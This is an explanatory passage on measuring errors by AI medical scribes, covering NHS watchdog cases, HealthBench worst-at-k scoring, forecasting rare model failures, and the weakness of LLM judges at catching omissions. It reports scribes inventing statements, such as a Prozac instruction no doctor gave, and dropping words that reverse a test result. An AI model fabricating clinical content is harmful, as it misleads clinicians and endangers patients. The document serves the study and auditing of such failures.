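*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes further cases from the watchdog. One scribe dropped "null" from a test result that read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the nerve coating. Another wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. Each case would count as one bad sentence in a rate like the one from Asgari and colleagues.

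These stories matter because the doctor who signs the note is the safeguard against a scribe's errors. Fox and colleagues explain that in Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation does not count as a medical device because a clinician reviews the summary. Patients are an unreliable second check, since nearly 90% of the people in the Healthwatch poll who had seen a health professional in the past year weren't aware of anyone using a scribe.

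These findings don't show that AI scribes do worse than doctors writing their own notes. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether they do, and one of its stories includes praise for a letter for being more accurate than usual. Fox and colleagues had no human-written notes for comparison, but they cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes from the same encounters.

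### The worst of several runs

A language model can write a good answer on one run and a dangerous one on the next, even with the same input. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test that grades answers to 5,000 health conversations using physicians' criteria, measures this with a score called worst-at-k. This is the expected lowest score among k answers to the same conversation, averaged across conversations.

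A tester with n answers to the same question doesn't have to pick k of them at random. Put the scores in order from lowest to highest, x₁ to xₙ. The answer in position i is the lowest of a random k exactly when the other k − 1 all come from the n − i answers above it. That gives the estimate

worst-at-k = Σᵢ xᵢ × C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For five answers that score 0.2, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, the result is:

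| k | 1 (the mean) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-at-k | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that the best models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but that worst-case performance was a third lower than average performance. The size of such a drop depends on how many responses are sampled for each prompt.

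Worst-at-k also doesn't isolate rare failures. Suppose one model scores 0.8 on a question, except in one run in a hundred, when it scores 0. Its mean is 0.79, and its worst-at-16 is 0.68. A second model never fails but scores either 0.6 or 1.0, with equal probability. Its mean is 0.80, and its worst-at-16 is 0.60. The first model does better on worst-at-16 because ordinary variation between runs lowers the score more reliably than a rare failure does. If a model makes the same dangerous mistake every time, its worst-at-k on that question equals its mean, so the measure adds no information.

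### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to contain

Researchers can also use repeated runs to predict failures at a scale too large to test, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

Their method starts from the probability that a given prompt produces the unwanted output in one run. A prompt that seems safe may have a probability of one in a million. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The theory of extreme values suggests that, for large n,

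−log Q(n) = A × n^(−β)

where A and β are constants. The researchers estimate them from the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and then extend the curve. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q by the same factor. In this invented example the factor is 0.75:

| Prompts | Highest probability expected | −log₁₀ Q | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 8 | Test |
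| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 6 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 4.5 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | 3.4 | Forecast |

The probabilities then combine as they do for the sentences in a note, except that the probability can differ from prompt to prompt. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test sizes, the share fell to 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. In that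 case, most forecasts were fairly good but some were too far off to be useful, which neither figure shows alone.

The method overestimated the risk more often than it underestimated it, which is the safer kind of error. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts.

Applying this to medical notes would be difficult. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could read the probability of the unwanted output directly from the model because it was one particular sentence. A fabrication has no fixed wording, so a tester would have to generate many notes from each consultation and check them all. If a detector did the checking, its false alarms could outnumber the real fabrications. When Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers, they ran each prompt at least 100 times and searched the answers for a keyword.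 Their forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones. That assumption would fail if a clinic started taking telephone appointments, where doctors can't physically examine patients, and two of the scribes made errors precisely when examinations were missing. The forecasts in the experiments never extended more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test.

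### Which lessons carry over

In medical notes, an error rate per sentence gives an invented drug the same weight as an invented detail about someone's sleep. A rate per note treats a note with one error the same as the worst note in the study by Fox and colleagues, which had 18 findings. The median note in that study had none, so a tail measure such as conditional value at risk would describe the worst notes better than either rate.

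Correct sentences can dilute the error rate in medical notes too. If a scribe adds 29 correct sentences to a 29-sentence note that contains an invented allergy, the error rate per sentence halves, but the allergy is still there. This is simple to fix, unlike with WER, by counting the notes that contain a severe error. Severe errors are also more common in notes than severe fabrications are in speech. They occur in 5.3% of notes, so a test of a few hundred notes would contain several.

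A medical note has no single correct reference, because two doctors could write quite different notes on the same consultation and both could be good. Testers therefore compare the note with the transcript. This works better for fabrications than for omissions, because testers can check whether a stated fact is in the transcript but have to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The strict reviewers in Fox's study accepted 24.6% of proposed fabrications and only 6.1% of proposed omissions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, they had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor who looks only at the allergy section might well count an allergy mentioned elsewhere as missing.

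This probably explains much of the disagreement between published audits. Omissions make up 54% to 86% of errors in the studies that Fox and colleagues compare, but 23% in their own.

Severity depends on the use, as it does for speech. A wrong name matters less if the clinic's record system fills in the name anyway. Excluding invented identities and dates, which access to the patient's record might have prevented, lowers the headline figure from 31.3% to 24.8%. Graders can also disagree about severity for the same use. The strict reviewers rated 2 of the 44 invented dates as highly important, but 12 were critical under a written clinical rubric.

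Language models used as judges often miss errors, especially omissions. Fox and colleagues summarise a companion study in which judges tried to tell faulty notes from clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when content had been added or altered and 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. The more sensitive of two improved methods caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones. In the main study, Claude Opus 5 proposed all the errors, so the count excludes any kind of error that the model cannot detect.

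It is less certain that a judge shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the note. This seems likely when both come from the same model family, but the study of the three scribes can't test it because the vendors didn't give the researchers even a version number.

Abstention, a remedy used for factual questions, does seem to help scribes too. When Asgari and colleagues revised their prompt to let the scribe mark a field as unknown, and also made several style changes, major unsupported sentences fell from four to one across 25 notes.

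### The case for keeping averages

That improvement also shows why averages are worth keeping. The researchers describe it as a 75% reduction, but five errors are too few to support any percentage. If the two prompts were equally good, chance would split five errors at least as unevenly as four to one about 38% of the time. Omissions of all kinds fell from 138 to 84 between the same two prompts. If errors are independent, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand comparisons. The evidence that the second prompt is better therefore comes from the common, mostly minor errors, because there are still too few severe ones to tell.

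Averages also show broad progress that a count of severe errors would miss for years. The doubling of HealthBench scores, for example, presumably reflects many answers that became more useful but were never dangerous. Minor errors also matter, because doctors spend time correcting them.

An average is also easier to compare between studies, provided that the unit is the same. A share of notes, for example, cannot be compared with a share of errors. The UC Davis physicians found accidental omissions in 18% of notes, and Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4%. The two studies used different scribes, consultations and reviewers, so the agreement may be partly luck.

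In practice, sample size limits how far severe-error rates can replace averages. NHS England tells organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate and audit their own notes. Fox and colleagues estimate that 115 notes are too few to distinguish two products whose overall error rates differ by ten percentage points. Distinguishing a scribe with severe errors in 5% of its notes from one with severe errors in 2.5% would take about 900 notes from each, by the formula used earlier for fabrication rates.
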